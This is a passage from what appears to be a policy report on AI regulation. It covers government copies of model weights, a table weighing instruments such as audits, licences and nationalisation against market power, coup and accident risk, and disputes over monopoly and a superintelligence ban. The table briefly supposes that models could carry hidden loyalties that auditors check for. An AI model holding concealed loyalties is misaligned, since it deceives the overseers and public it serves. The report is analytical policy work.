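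If the government holds copies of the models, a president could also end up with the weights of every leading one. The bill limits requests to what the programme needs, but has no rule about who else in government may use the copies. To reduce this risk, testers could examine models on the developers' premises, or Congress could require a second, independent body to approve any use of a copy for another purpose. The Energy Department might also gain from recommending nationalisation, because it has its own laboratories and AI supercomputers. Congress could avoid repeating the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest by giving the study of nationalisation to another body.

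### Effects on market power, coups and accidents

The table gives the likely direction of each instrument's effects. The entries are judgements, because nobody has measured most of these effects in the AI industry.

| Instrument | Market power | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of accidents | Helps one, harms another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | Falls | May fall: more independent developers | May rise: more racing | Possibly |
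| Separating cloud from models | Falls in cloud computing | Little change | Uncertain | Possibly: developers lose funding |
| Independent audits | May rise: fixed costs | Falls if auditors check for hidden loyalties | Falls | Possibly |
| Licences for developers | Rises: harder to enter | Uncertain: more checks, fewer rivals | Falls | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Little change | Falls: plots are harder to hide | Falls | No |
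| Reports on internal models | Little change | Falls if several bodies receive them | Falls, unless rivals learn who is ahead | Possibly |
| Legal liability | May rise: small firms fear ruin | Little change: courts act too late | Falls | Possibly |
| Open-weight models | Falls | Falls if close to the frontier | Rises: nobody can recall them | Yes |
| Public models below the frontier | Falls slightly | Falls slightly: a backup supplier | Little change | No |
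| Non-voting public shares | Little change | Little change | May rise: a motive for weak rules | Possibly |
| State-led single project | Rises | Rises: one chain of command | May fall: less racing | Yes |
| Pacing agreement | Rises: rivals limit output | Uncertain | Falls if developers comply | Yes |
| Mission lock | Little change | Falls slightly if overseers are independent | Falls slightly | No |

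### Disagreements that remain

The nonprofits in the joint lawsuit disagree about whether a safe monopoly would be acceptable. Steinhauser's stated complaint is about control, and companies could in principle answer it by proving that their models were safe. That proof would not satisfy Phil Aroneanu, whose Irreplaceable Education Fund is another plaintiff, because he wants the freeze to continue until the American people also "have a say and a stake" in AI's future.

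Safety researchers disagree about monopoly, partly because they estimate the dangers differently. Suppose that merging all developers halved the chance of a catastrophic accident but raised the chance of a seizure of power from 2 to 7 per cent. Someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would favour the merger if the chance of an accident had been 20 per cent, because it would fall by ten points while the chance of a seizure of power rose by five. They would oppose the merger if the chance of an accident had been 4 per cent, because it would fall by only two points. These numbers are invented, and researchers have no reliable way to estimate the real ones.

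People also disagree about whether to trust the state with the strongest systems. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced development and create a Department of AI to approve later models. Several employees of leading developers have endorsed their bill, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A critic of corporate power and workers worried about extinction can support the same regulator. Others fear giving so much authority to an administration that has punished a developer for criticising it, because it could delay approval for a company it disliked.

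Whether delay favours incumbents depends on which developers it restricts. If a developer three months behind the leader and the leader itself both stop work for six months, the follower will still be three months behind, and it may run out of money while the leader has income from existing customers. If the rule stops only models better than today's best, the follower can catch up during the pause, so the rule would help smaller developers at first. A queue for licences that every developer had to join would probably help the incumbents.
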